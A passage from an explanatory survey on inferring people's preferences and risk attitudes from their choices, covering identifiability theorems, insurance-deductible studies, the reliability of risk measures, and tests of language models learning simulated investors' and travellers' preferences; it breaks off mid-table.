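So far the woman has pursued her goals sensibly, given the odds as she sees or weighs them, but people also forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn about someone without knowing how rational that person is. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which is the process that turns her wants into actions, biases included. They assume that the observer already knows exactly what she would do in every situation in their model. They prove that even this knowledge rules out no reward function, because for any set of wants some planner would produce the same behaviour.

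The woman who takes an umbrella at a 30% chance of rain may dislike getting soaked and choose what she prefers. Or she may love getting soaked and always choose what she likes least. Or she may want nothing and carry the umbrella by reflex. All three explanations predict the same behaviour every morning.

Occam's razor, the rule scientists often use to choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, does not rule out the stranger accounts, even though most people would find them far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. The reflex account is among the shortest possible, because it needs only a description of her behaviour and the statement that she wants nothing. The account in which she loves getting soaked is about as long as the ordinary one, because it only reverses both her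 wants and her way of pursuing them.

The account that most people would accept is probably longer than the reflex one, because it has to include which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's tastes would have to include how much of each price was due to bias. The claim about length is a conjecture, and the results about simplicity also require a reasonable choice of programming language. But the reversed account is troubling even without the conjecture, because a system that adopted it would conclude that people want the opposite of what they want.

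Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as sensible behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply. They point out that people often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, and so must share some of these assumptions. Laidlaw and Russell's theorems also rely on such an assumption, that the office worker makes the best use of the facts she considers.

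### When the model of the person is wrong

An observer who accepts the need for assumptions can still choose bad ones. Skalse and Abate expect every practical model of how wants lead to actions to be wrong to some degree, because a complete one would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. In tests they cite, inaccurate models led to large errors about what someone wanted, and better models reduced those errors.

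Most methods inaccurately assume that people discount exponentially, meaning that each day of delay reduces a reward's value to them by the same proportion. Someone who discounts this way never abandons a plan merely because time has passed. Behavioural research suggests that people are better described by hyperbolic discounting, in which a short delay matters a great deal when a reward is close and much less when it is distant. As a result, people make plans that they later drop.

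*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a value of −1, exercising one step later has a value of −16, and the benefits one step after that have a value of 30. The person divides the value of anything one step away by 2 and anything two steps away by 3. Before she buys, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she doesn't exercise. If she did not foresee this, she will pay for a gym she never uses.

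Someone who enjoyed owning a membership card and had no interest in exercise would leave the same record. An AI assistant with only that record could not tell whether to book a class or cancel the membership. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that when people discount hyperbolically, their behaviour does not contain enough information to identify the best course of action for them, even if the observer has the right model of how they discount.

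### Circumstances that look like values

An observer can also mistake a person's situation for her character. A household with $600 in the bank may choose a low deductible because a $1,000 bill would leave it unable to pay the rent. Barseghyan and colleagues warn that this fear of running out of cash can look like an aversion to risk. It can also affect fairly wealthy households if most of their wealth is in assets they cannot sell quickly.

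The conclusion also depends on which options the observer thinks the person considered. Barseghyan and colleagues imagine a gambler who bets $10 on black at roulette and loses 53 cents on average. He could have bet on a single number, which is much riskier but, with the payout they assume, would lose only 26 cents on average. His choice looks cautious compared with that bet, but reckless compared with keeping his $10, since he accepts both a risk and an average loss. The casino's record doesn't show which alternative he had in mind. An insurer has the same problem if its customers also looked at other companies' policies, or never thought of going without insurance. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work which found that a wrong assumption about someone's options can have catastrophic effects on an observer's inferences.

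Some people end up with an option without really choosing it. Suppose an employer enrols its staff in a cheap health plan unless they pick another. An employee who never opened the enrolment letter has the same record as one who compared every plan and decided to accept the risk of large bills. Both may keep the plan when prices change the following year. Ericson, Kircher and colleagues (2020) note in *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus* that because of this inertia, people's responses to a new set of options may not reflect which one they prefer.

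Others choose with poor information. Handel and Kolstad (2013), in *Health Insurance for Humans*, explain that economists typically account for how ill people are likely to be, then treat the remaining lasting differences in their choice of plan as differences in attitude to risk. This is a mistake if some people do not understand the plans, or avoid one because they expect it to be a nuisance to use. When Handel and Kolstad (2015) added measures of these obstacles to their model in the later version of the study, *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, their estimates of people's risk aversion fell meaningfully, because part of what had looked like caution was confusion or a wish to avoid hassle.

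Some choices do not fit any plausible attitude to risk. In one insurance study that Barseghyan and colleagues describe, 13% of households chose an option that no level of risk aversion allowed by the researchers' model could explain. A system that had to give every customer a risk score would still score these households.

### Preferences and values

Even a perfect estimate of r or c might not capture what a person values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a preference is a "thin" concept, because it ranks one option above another without giving any reason. Concepts such as health, beauty and humour are "thick", because they describe a thing as well as judging it. On this view, people construct preferences from such values when they face a choice. They judge the options in several respects, weigh these judgements against each other as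 far as they can, and then decide.

Suppose two office workers both stay home when their risk of being infectious reaches 20%. One thinks it unfair to expose her colleagues, and the other is afraid that they will blame her. Both have a c of 0.2, and their records match. If they moved to a workplace where nobody could trace an infection, the first would still stay home at 20%, but the second might start coming to work with a cough. An observer would need to know their reasons to predict this difference.

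Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people sometimes have no exchange rate between two values. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone might be unable to say which is better and yet not consider them equally good. She still has to choose, and an observer who applied the usual formulas would infer from her decision how much freedom she was willing to give up for security, although she had never settled on an amount.

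This objection is stronger for rare, momentous decisions than for everyday ones. A person who has woken up with a cough fifty times may well have settled on a rule, and that rule will help predict what she does next time, whatever her reasons. But the objection still limits what anyone can conclude about her politics or deeper commitments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that decisions alone may contain too little information about people's values, and that language models could supply some of the missing information because they have learned how people use evaluative words.

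### How an observer can do better

The simplest way to learn what people believe is to ask them. A survey can ask drivers for the percent chance that they will make a collision claim in the next year. According to Barseghyan and colleagues, many studies have found that people are willing and able to answer such questions, and that their answers are consistent with one another when the subject is relevant to their lives. If the woman with the $1,000 policy says 10%, the table gives an r of 0. But nobody can check that she acted on the belief she reported, and an answer of 7.5% would raise the estimate of r to 0.00006.

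Several decisions by the same person can also separate aversion to risk from beliefs. Suppose the woman can also buy a policy with a $5,000 deductible, which covers half of the $10,000 loss. If she thinks the chance of loss is 10% and does not mind risk, she will pay up to $500 for it, half of what she would pay for full cover. If she thinks the chance is 5% and has an r of 0.00014, she will pay up to about $650, because the policy removes the half of the loss she fears most. The most she will pay for each policy, taken together, identifies both her r and the probability she acts on. Determining whether that probability is a belief or a decision weight would take a second kind of loss.

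Ericson and colleagues apply the same principle to whole populations. Their method uses only people's choices from sets of insurance plans and does not assume that those people's beliefs are accurate. When they tried it on health plans sold through a public exchange in Massachusetts, they found that people must have differed in how much risk they thought they faced, but could not rule out that everyone had the same attitude to risk. The plans on offer were not varied enough to show whether attitudes differed, even for a population, and an observer of one customer usually has much less evidence.

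A different approach is to build people's biases into the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers a person's tastes, false beliefs and susceptibility to temptation together. In one test, a simulated person walks through a small town to find lunch. He eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once, and on the way to the cafe he takes a long detour that avoids passing a doughnut shop. A standard model infers that he prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as random error. Their program gives a 59% probability that he prefers the cafe, since someone who expects to give in to temptation has a reason to take the detour.

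Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought he preferred the cafe. The agreement is encouraging, but the judges were almost evenly divided, and there was no real person whose tastes could show who was right. The test also relies on the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because it uses human judgement as the standard. Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such programs.

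A model with a list of biases will also go wrong if the list is incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore favour assuming "resource rationality", which means that many apparent mistakes are sensible ways to use limited time and mental effort. For example, someone who buys the same insurance every year may be saving herself an evening of reading. On this assumption, an observer would give more weight to decisions that people made after long thought, and could reject the theory that a woman carries an umbrella because she loves getting wet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found. Resource rationality is itself a normative assumption, though a more plausible one than a bare preference for simplicity.

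### What a manipulator needs

These obstacles protect people less than they might seem to, because someone who wants to exploit a person may not need to know her values. The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof can predict everything a person does without being able to tell what she wants. Evans and colleagues give the example of a man who smokes every day, wishes he could quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict his smoking very well without identifying what he values, and a tobacco company could use those predictions to decide when to send him a coupon.

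The insurer in the earlier example likewise does not need to know why a woman will pay $1,000 for a policy. The reason matters when the insurer wants to sell her something new. If it offered to cover half the loss for $600, she would accept if she were risk averse and believed the chance of loss was 5%, and refuse if she were indifferent to risk and believed it was 10%. Her reason also determines which sales pitch would work. If she overestimates the risk, a competitor could win her over by showing her the true figures. But an insurer with many customers could try different offers and see who buys, without finding out why.

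Recognising manipulation is harder than carrying it out. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system may be manipulating or overriding a person's preferences when it pushes her into situations where she acts very badly, judged by those preferences. An auditor or a protective AI assistant would need to know what she wants to apply that test, whereas a manipulator would only need to predict how she will react.

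## Insurance records and surveys: how steady is the attitude to be recovered?

An insurer that sells one woman a $1,000 policy cannot tell whether she is cautious or expects a loss. Economists with the records of thousands of customers can better distinguish the two, because they can estimate the customers' risks from their claims. They have used such records to estimate how much people's attitudes to risk differ, and to check whether someone who is cautious about her car is also cautious about her home, her medical bills and her savings.

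### Car insurance in Israel

Cohen and Einav (2007), in *Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice*, studied all 105,800 people who took out a new policy with one Israeli car insurer in its first five years, from 1994 to 1999. The company offered each customer four deductibles. 81% took the regular deductible, 18% paid extra for a low one, and 1% chose one of the two highest. On average, the low deductible cost another $55 a year and saved the customer $182 on each claim. A customer who cares only about her average cost should buy it if she expects more than 0.3 claims a year (55/182), but the average customer made 0.245.

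The 18% might have expected more claims than other people, or disliked risk more, or both. Their claims show that risk was part of the reason, since they made 0.309 claims a year and customers with the regular deductible made 0.232. To find out how much was left for risk aversion to explain, Cohen and Einav work out the attitude at which a customer would be indifferent between the two deductibles:

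r ≈ (Δp / (λΔd) − 1) / d̄

Here r is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion from the previous section, Δp is the extra premium for the low deductible, Δd is the difference between the deductibles, and d̄ is their average. λ is the number of claims the customer expects in a year, so the low deductible saves her λΔd on average. The more Δp exceeds λΔd, the more risk averse she must be to buy the low deductible.

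Suppose a driver pays $55 to cut her deductible from $455 to $273, which is close to the average offer. What her choice shows depends heavily on λ:

| Claims she expects per year | Average saving from the low deductible | Lowest r that explains her choice | Most she would risk losing on a coin toss to win $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | $55 | about 0 | $100 |
| 0.245 | $45 | 0.0006 | $94 |
| 0.15 | $27 | 0.0028 | $78 |

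The insurer does not know any one driver's λ, and a year of claims is weak evidence of it. A driver who expects 0.15 claims a year has an 86% chance of making none, and a driver who expects 0.245 has a 78% chance. But the claims of 105,800 customers together show how much λ varies. If everyone had the same λ and claims arrived at random, a standard formula would give the number of customers with no claims, one claim, two claims and so on. The more λ varies, the more the number of customers with several claims exceeds that prediction. Cohen and Einav could then calculate how many purchases of low deductibles this variation explained, and attribute the rest to differences in risk aversion. It helped that the company had offered similar customers different prices, by changing the upper limit on its deductibles from time to time and experimenting with its price formula for six months.

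Cohen and Einav found that customers differed enormously in their risk aversion. The median customer hardly minded risk when about $100 was at stake. A customer with the average level of risk aversion would accept a coin toss to win $100 only if she stood to lose no more than $56. A minority of extremely cautious customers pulled the average far above the median. Under another common assumption about utility, the $56 becomes $77, but the wide spread appeared in every version of the model. The relationship between risk aversion and risky driving was much less stable. In the main model, riskier drivers tended to be more risk averse, with a correlation of 0.84 after allowing for their known characteristics, but the correlation fell almost to −1 when Cohen and Einav changed their assumption about how claims arise.

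These estimates describe a population and are much less informative about any one customer, whose file usually contains a single choice and no claims. Age, sex, type of car, driving history and the insurer's other information about customers accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in risk aversion, measured on a logarithmic scale. Women's risk-aversion coefficients were about 20% higher than men's, a small difference given that some customers are many times more risk averse than others.

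There was some evidence that the attitudes were consistent. Customers who also insured their windscreens were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the low deductible, and those who bought cover for towing or for their car stereo were about 2 points more likely. More than 97% of customers who renewed kept the same deductible, but Cohen and Einav are cautious about this figure because people may give a renewal less thought than a first purchase. Sales staff also influenced the first choice. Company executives told Cohen and Einav that staff had increasingly concentrated on the regular deductible, which would make customers look less risk averse than they were.

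### Small risks that people treat as larger

Cohen and Einav's main model assumes that customers know their own claim rates and weigh them accurately. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) allowed for people who act as if a risk were larger or smaller than it is. They studied 4,170 American households that had bought car and home insurance from the same company. Each household chose three deductibles, one for collisions, one for other damage to the car and one for the home. The researchers used about 2.6 million yearly records of the company's customers to estimate each household's chance of making each kind of claim. The averages were 6.9% for collisions, 2.1% for other damage to the car and 8.4% for the home.

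Each menu had more than two deductibles, which let Barseghyan and colleagues separate risk aversion from distorted probabilities, as the woman's top prices for full and half cover did in the previous section. The households behaved as if a 2% chance of a claim were about 8%, a 5% chance about 11% and a 10% chance about 16%. Once the researchers allowed for this, their estimate of r fell from 0.0129 to 0.00064, a twentieth as large. On the first estimate, a household would risk losing at most about $30 on a coin toss to win $100. On the second, it would risk about $94 if it treated each side of the coin as a 50% chance. An observer who used the simpler model would conclude that these households hated losing money, when most of their caution came from how they treated small probabilities. The records could not show whether the households were overweighting the risks or misjudging them.

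Barseghyan and colleagues also tested whether loss aversion could produce the same pattern. In the version they tested, a household feels a claim as a loss compared with what it had expected, so it treats a chance μ as μ + Λμ(1 − μ), where Λ is the strength of its loss aversion. For a 2% chance to count as 8%, Λ would have to be about 3, but a 10% chance would then count as 37%, far above the 16% they estimated. Loss aversion alone therefore cannot explain the choices, although it may contribute to them.

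Even this richer model left a lot of individual behaviour unexplained. It includes a random element for choices that a household's preferences do not account for. When Barseghyan and colleagues simulated the households' decisions with and without it, the two versions produced the same choice only 56% of the time for collisions, 43% for other damage to the car and 50% for the home, though at least 82% of the simulated choices were within one step of each other on the deductible menu. A single deductible can therefore indicate a household's preferences roughly, but an observer who treated it as exactly what the household wanted would be wrong about half the time.

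### One person, several choices

In 2011 Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum used people's choices of car and home insurance deductibles to test whether a person's aversion to risk is the same in different settings. They estimated it separately for three similar choices and rejected the hypothesis that it was the same in all three.

That is a demanding test, because it compares exact levels of risk aversion and depends on the model used to estimate them. In *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (2012), Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues asked only whether people who take less risk than their colleagues in one area also take less in others. They studied 12,752 American employees of the aluminium producer Alcoa, which introduced new benefits in 2004. The employees chose health, prescription drug, dental, and short- and long-term disability insurance, as well as investments for their 401(k) retirement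 accounts. Within each area, Einav and colleagues could rank the options by how much financial risk they left with the employee.

They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two choices put the employees in the same order of caution and 0 if the two orders are unrelated:

| Pair of choices | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability insurance | 0.59 |
| Health and prescription drug insurance | 0.40 |
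| Health and dental insurance | 0.24 |
| Health and short-term disability insurance | 0.23 |
| Health insurance and retirement investments | 0.06 |
| Long-term disability insurance and retirement investments | 0.03 |

The average over all fifteen pairs was 0.19. The correlations fell only slightly when Einav and colleagues controlled for the employees' predicted and actual claims, which suggests they weren't mainly due to some employees being more likely to need every kind of insurance. The format may have raised the correlations between insurance choices. Employees made all five of these choices on one worksheet during the same few weeks, so someone who ticked the most generous option in every row would look consistent whatever her reason. They chose their investments separately.

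Einav and colleagues regard the agreement as substantial. An employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as a detailed set of demographic facts did. An observer who sees several of a customer's policies is therefore better placed to predict another than one who knows only the customer's age, sex and salary. But the advantage mostly disappears outside insurance. The link between health insurance and investments was stronger among older and better-paid employees, yet even among the best paid the correlation was only about 0.08. An automated adviser that chose a client's investments based on her health plan would do little better than guessing.

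Einav and colleagues also estimated that a single attitude to risk could explain the choices of just over 30% of employees across all six areas, even though they allowed the general level of caution to differ from one area to the next.

### Surveys and laboratory tasks

Insurance records cover few kinds of decision, and people may keep the same policy out of inertia, so it is hard to tell from the records whether their attitudes to risk last. Researchers have therefore also questioned and tested the same people repeatedly. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 of these long-running studies, with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of attitudes to risk. Some measures asked people how willing they are to take risks, others asked how often they do risky things such as drinking or gambling, and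 the rest gave them a task, such as choosing between lotteries.

Bagaïni and colleagues estimated the reliability of each kind of measure, which is the share of the differences between people's scores that does not come from random error. It was 0.61 for stated willingness, 0.60 for reported frequency and 0.25 for tasks. Reliability also varied with the behaviour measured. It was 0.91 for reports of smoking but only 0.18 for reports of ethically risky behaviour. Among the tasks, it ranged from 0.33 for investment to 0.21 for insurance tasks, which are the most like the choices in insurers' records.

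Measures have convergent validity if they agree with other measures of the same supposed trait. Here the average correlation between two measures was only 0.17. If scores follow a bell curve, whichever of two people looks more cautious on one measure will also look more cautious on the other about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Questions about willingness correlated best with each other, at 0.41, while tasks correlated with other tasks at 0.20. Measures of different kinds had an average correlation of about 0.1 or less.

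Random error limits how closely two measures can agree, even if they measure the same thing, but Bagaïni and colleagues found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. Agreement depended far more on whether the two measures were of the same kind and concerned the same area of life. The researchers conclude that the measures may capture different things. That would be a more serious problem for an observer than noise, because more data of the same kind would not solve it.

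### What a reliability of 0.25 means for one person

Researchers can still find differences between large groups when a measure has low reliability, because random errors largely cancel out in an average. Low reliability matters much more when the aim is to learn about one person.

Suppose a woman's score on a task is more cautious than 84% of people's, or one standard deviation above the average. Some of that is probably luck, so the best guess about her true attitude is closer to the average. How much closer depends on the reliability. If true attitudes and errors both follow bell curves, the results are:

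| Reliability | Best guess of her true position | Chance that she is less cautious than average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (tasks) | More cautious than 69% of people | 28% |
| 0.61 (stated willingness) | More cautious than 78% | 11% |
| 0.91 (reports of smoking) | More cautious than 83% | Under 0.1% |

If an adviser relied on one typical task and sold a cautious portfolio to everyone with her score, more than a quarter of those people would actually be bolder than average. The table's figures also depend on the task measuring the attitude the adviser cares about. If the adviser wants to know how she will behave in a falling stock market, the low agreement between measures makes the inference even weaker.

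Repeating a measure can reduce the error. If one task has a reliability of R, the average of n equally good tasks has a reliability of:

nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

If a single task has a reliability (R) of 0.25, nine tasks together would reach 0.75 and 27 would reach 0.9. An observer with a long record of someone's decisions might therefore recover an attitude that a researcher with one short task could not. But this calculation holds only if all the tasks measure the same attitude and their errors are independent.

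### A steady trait in how people describe themselves

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, found that there is a general attitude to risk, although the meta-analysis might suggest otherwise. This attitude hardly appears in choices between gambles. They gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin a full day of tests, including 39 measures of risk-taking, and looked for a factor common to all the measures, much as psychologists look for general intelligence behind scores on different puzzles.

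A general factor accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the measures. When 109 of the participants came back six months later, their scores on this factor correlated at 0.85 with their earlier ones, which suggests a lasting trait. The average correlation for the individual tasks was 0.46, higher than the meta-analysis would suggest but well below the 0.68 for questions about willingness to take risks.

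The general factor came from people's reports of their attitudes and habits, and it explained little or none of their behavior in the tasks. Task results correlated on average at only 0.06 with stated willingness to take risks and at 0.08 with each other. Frey and colleagues also ranked everyone from most to least daring on each task. People's average ranks were almost what random ordering would produce, whereas the same people would have repeatedly ranked near the top if the tasks had measured one trait. Correcting for measurement error raised the correlations but did not close the gap between tasks and self-reports.

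Frey and colleagues think people's consistency across questionnaires reflects more than a fixed but inaccurate picture of themselves, which is how an economist might explain it. In research on impulsivity, a related trait, people's descriptions of themselves correlate at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who know them, while the figure for tasks is about 0.1. Self-reports of impulsivity and self-control also predict outcomes such as drug use and financial security better than tasks do.

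At least in the laboratory, what people say about themselves is steadier than what they choose, which complicates the case for revealed preference. A chatbot may therefore learn something more lasting from a user's remarks about her own caution than from offering her a few gambles. A remark such as "I'm careful with money" may help to predict roughly what she will do, but it contains no odds or amounts, so it does not show how much she would give up to avoid a loss.

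### More than one kind of caution

Laboratory tasks may also perform poorly because researchers have measured the wrong kind of caution. *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* (Schneider and Sutter, 2026) distinguishes risk aversion from two other attitudes, prudence and temperance. A prudent person would rather face an unavoidable risk when she is well off than when she is badly off. A temperate person prefers to spread separate risks across different circumstances rather than face them all in the same one.

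Suppose a girl will receive either $40 or $100, depending on a coin toss, and must choose which of the two amounts will be followed by a second toss, in which she wins or loses $20. If the second toss follows the $100, she ends with $40, $80 or $120. If it follows the $40, she ends with $20, $60 or $100. Both choices have an average of $70 and the same variance, the usual measure of spread. Disliking variance therefore gives her no reason to prefer either, but a prudent girl would put the second toss after the $100, to avoid the risk of ending with only $20.

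Schneider and Sutter tested 658 pupils, nearly all aged 10 to 18, at four German schools. Each pupil made 18 choices between a certain payment and a gamble with an even chance of either of two amounts. The first choice was between 70 tokens for certain and a gamble for 140 or nothing. The certain amount was lowered if the pupil took it and raised if the pupil gambled, until the researchers had a good estimate of what the gamble was worth to that pupil. They repeated this for six gambles to trace how the value of extra money changed for each pupil, and calculated all three attitudes from the shape of the resulting curve.

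They then compared these attitudes with what the pupils reported about their lives. Prudence was related to health-related behaviour, especially compulsive smartphone use, and the relationship held when the measure also included smoking, drinking and being overweight. Risk aversion was unrelated to any of these, though it was related to other things, including environmentally friendly behaviour and efforts to prevent mishaps. A researcher who had measured only risk aversion would have concluded that attitudes to risk had nothing to do with the pupils' health-related behaviour.

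Schneider and Sutter also offer a reason why a simple survey question about willingness to take risks often predicts behaviour when tasks do not. In their data, the answers were as closely related to prudence and temperance as to risk aversion. The question therefore captured several attitudes at once, which helps with prediction but makes the answer harder to interpret. The finding is encouraging for choice-based methods because a few well-designed choices revealed something about health behaviour that the standard measure missed. However, the pupils reported their own behaviour, and adults may differ. Most ordinary records also contain no such choices, and an observer who reduces each person to one coefficient would not notice that this information was missing.

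### Why long records might do better, and why they might not

A laboratory task tests people on a single day, in an unfamiliar situation and usually with little money at stake. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that such a tightly structured setting may override people's usual tendencies. Scores may also reflect how well people handle numbers, and it takes many trials to measure a lasting trait. Someone asked about her general willingness to take risks can draw on years of experience. A bank or an insurer also has records of a customer's real decisions over many years, about sums that matter to the customer. The reliability of 0.25 is therefore a poor guide to what such a company could learn, and may be much too low.

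The high figure for smoking shows that a record of behaviour can be very steady even when it relies on self-reports. But a habit can persist for reasons that have little to do with a person's attitude to risk. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that the frequency of risky behaviour also depends on opportunity and, in some cases, addiction. Someone who has no car to drive, for example, will report no dangerous driving year after year, whatever her attitude to risk.

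A longer record does not always contain more evidence. A customer whose policy renews automatically for nine years has nine entries in the insurer's database but may have made only one decision, so any mistake in the first entry will appear in all the others. Similarly, when Frey and colleagues combined several lottery tasks into one score, it was not much more stable over six months than the separate tasks. The most informative record would contain many fresh decisions of different kinds, but few organisations have such a record.

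### Health plans and health priorities

In their 2018 survey, Barseghyan and colleagues call estimating risk preferences from health-insurance data "especially challenging" and say this is probably why so few researchers have made it their main aim. People's priorities about health itself are even harder to infer from these data, because a health plan mostly determines who pays for treatment.

Einav and colleagues compared health plans at Alcoa that differed almost entirely in how much of each bill the employee paid, which made them useful for studying attitudes to financial risk. About 11% of employees had instead joined a health maintenance organisation, a type of plan that typically limits members to its own network of doctors. That choice may reveal more about what a person wants from medical care, but the study left these employees out, partly because it was unclear what they were buying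 or how to rank it by risk. Cohen and Einav preferred car deductibles to health plans for a similar reason, since people may choose a health plan on grounds unrelated to financial risk.

Even as evidence about money, the choice of plan is ambiguous. Alcoa's second most generous plan cost employees $325 a year less than the most generous one, but would have left them with about $351 more in medical bills on average. An employee who disliked risk and expected average bills should have paid for the most generous plan. Even a cautious employee might sensibly have saved the $325 if she expected to stay healthy. The choice therefore depends heavily on how ill a person expects to be, which has more to do with health than with priorities. The cheaper plan was also the default, so some of the 26% who had it may never have chosen it.

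About four in five employees were also choosing for a spouse or children, and the average employee's benefits covered 2.9 people. One woman might take the most generous plan because she wants every available screening test and would accept ten false alarms to avoid one missed cancer. Another who avoids tests whenever she can might take the same plan because her son has asthma.

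## Tests in which AI models infer preferences from choices

An economist who estimates a policyholder's attitude to risk from her insurance choices can't check the estimate, because her true attitude can't be observed directly. Researchers who test AI models can avoid this problem by deciding for themselves what a simulated investor or traveller wants. They calculate what she would choose, show those choices to a model, and ask it to advise her on new ones. They can then measure how well the advice fits the preferences they gave her.

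### Investors with known preferences

Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024) ran such a test with simulated investors in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*. The April 2026 revision covers GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each investor has $100 to split between two assets. One pays $1 a unit if a fair coin lands heads, and the other pays $1 a unit if it lands tails. Prices range from $1 to $10 a unit and change from one problem to the next.

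Two numbers describe each investor. One is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. The other is β, the strength of her disappointment aversion, which is a tendency to give the worse outcome more weight than its probability justifies. If u is the utility of an amount of money, she values a split at:

w × u(better outcome) + (1 − w) × u(worse outcome), where w = 1/(2 + β)

If β is 0, she gives both outcomes of the coin flip equal weight. If β is 0.5, she gives the worse outcome 60% of the weight. If β is negative, she gives more weight to the better outcome.

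One split cannot separate the two traits. The woman who bought 40 heads tickets and 10 tails tickets, when tails tickets cost twice as much, had a coefficient of 0.5, but that calculation gave both sides of the coin equal weight. Someone with a β of 0.5 and a coefficient of only 0.21 would have bought the same tickets. Their purchases differ at other prices:

| Price of a tails ticket, compared with heads | Heads tickets per tails ticket (coefficient 0.5, β 0) | Heads tickets per tails ticket (coefficient 0.21, β 0.5) |
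|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2 | 1 |
| 2 times | 4 | 4 |
| 3 times | 9 | 28 |

The disappointment-averse buyer buys equal numbers of the two tickets, and so takes no risk, whenever one ticket costs at most 1.5 times as much as the other. In general the limit is 1 + β. Someone who is only risk averse always buys at least slightly more of the cheaper ticket. An observer who sees choices at enough different prices can therefore work out both traits.

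Kim and colleagues created investors with a β between −0.9 and 0.9 and a coefficient between 0.2 and 0.95. They showed each model 1, 5, 25 or 125 of an investor's past splits and asked it to recommend splits for 25 new pairs of prices. The models saw the prices and the choices, but not the formula or the traits. They repeated each request 30 times, because a model's answers vary, and measured how far the recommendations were from the investor's best splits. They also calculated which traits would best explain the recommended splits, to see whether the model had found the investor's preferences or only imitated her choices.

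### Good advice without the right preferences

The median participant in an earlier experiment with real people had a β of about 0.12 and a coefficient of about 0.45. For a simulated investor with similar parameters, GPT-5's recommendations were on average within 5% of the best splits when it was given only five past choices, and they were no better when it was given 125.

GPT-5's recommendations implied roughly the right risk aversion for this investor, and the estimate became more accurate as the history grew. But the implied β stayed near zero, as if she weighted both sides of the coin equally. She gives the better outcome 47.6% of the weight instead of 50%. Because this difference is small, a system can miss the trait completely and still recommend nearly the right splits, so its accuracy with typical investors would not reveal the mistake.

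The mistake was costly for some other investors. For example, if one asset cost twice as much as the other, an investor with a β of 0.2 and a coefficient of 0.2 would want about thirteen units of the cheaper asset for each unit of the more expensive one. Even after seeing 125 of her choices, GPT-5 recommended roughly equal amounts of the two at almost all prices. It did not recover disappointment aversion across most of the range of investors, though it made some progress when β was 0.9.

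GPT-5 also made a cruder error when it had only one choice to learn from. An investor had spent almost all her money on asset A, which was much cheaper than the other asset. GPT-5 copied her choice without accounting for the reason, A's low price, and recommended spending almost everything on A even when A was far more expensive. Since the coin is fair, spending the same money on the other asset would have given her the same chance of a larger payment.

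The three models differed greatly. Gemini's recommendations mostly did not improve when it was given 125 choices instead of 5, and often got worse, except for investors with strong disappointment aversion. Claude's recommendations improved for most kinds of investor, and Claude recovered both traits. Kim and colleagues also gave the same histories to three ordinary statistical learners, one of which finds the past problems with the most similar prices and averages the investor's choices in them. All three learners improved much more consistently than GPT-5, so the histories contained information that GPT-5 had not used.

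These comparisons measure improvement rather than accuracy. A learner that does badly with five choices has more room to improve than one that is already within 5%, so the results do not show that the statistical learners would have advised the typical investor better. One of them, a random forest, also had trouble recovering values of β between 0 and 0.3, the range that includes the median person.

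The results are a poor guide to the limits of AI systems at the end of 2026. All three language models date from 2025, and the differences between them suggest that the failures come from particular models rather than from the task. A system that can write and run programs could also fit a statistical learner, or the formula itself, to a client's history.

### Choosing flights

An assistant that books travel has to learn how much a customer cares about several things at once, often from only a few bookings. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this with a simulated traveller who chooses among three flights in each of five rounds. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each round, the assistant recommends a flight and then learns which one the traveller wanted.

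Each traveller has a hidden weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 on each feature of a flight, and picks the flight with the highest weighted sum of features. For example, a cheap, slow flight might score 0.2 for price and 0.9 for duration, and a faster, more expensive one 0.6 and 0.3. A traveller with a weight of −1 on price and −0.5 on duration would pick the cheap flight, because its total is −0.65 and the fast flight's is −0.75. If the two weights were swapped, the totals would be −1 and −0.6, and she would pick the fast flight.

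Qiu and colleagues compared the models with an ideal Bayesian assistant, a program that starts by treating all 624 possible travellers as equally likely. After each round it rules out those who would have chosen differently, and it bases its next recommendation on the rest. No system could do better on average with the same information. After each round, the researchers tested every assistant on 100 new sets of flights, where a random guess would be right a third of the time:

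| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |
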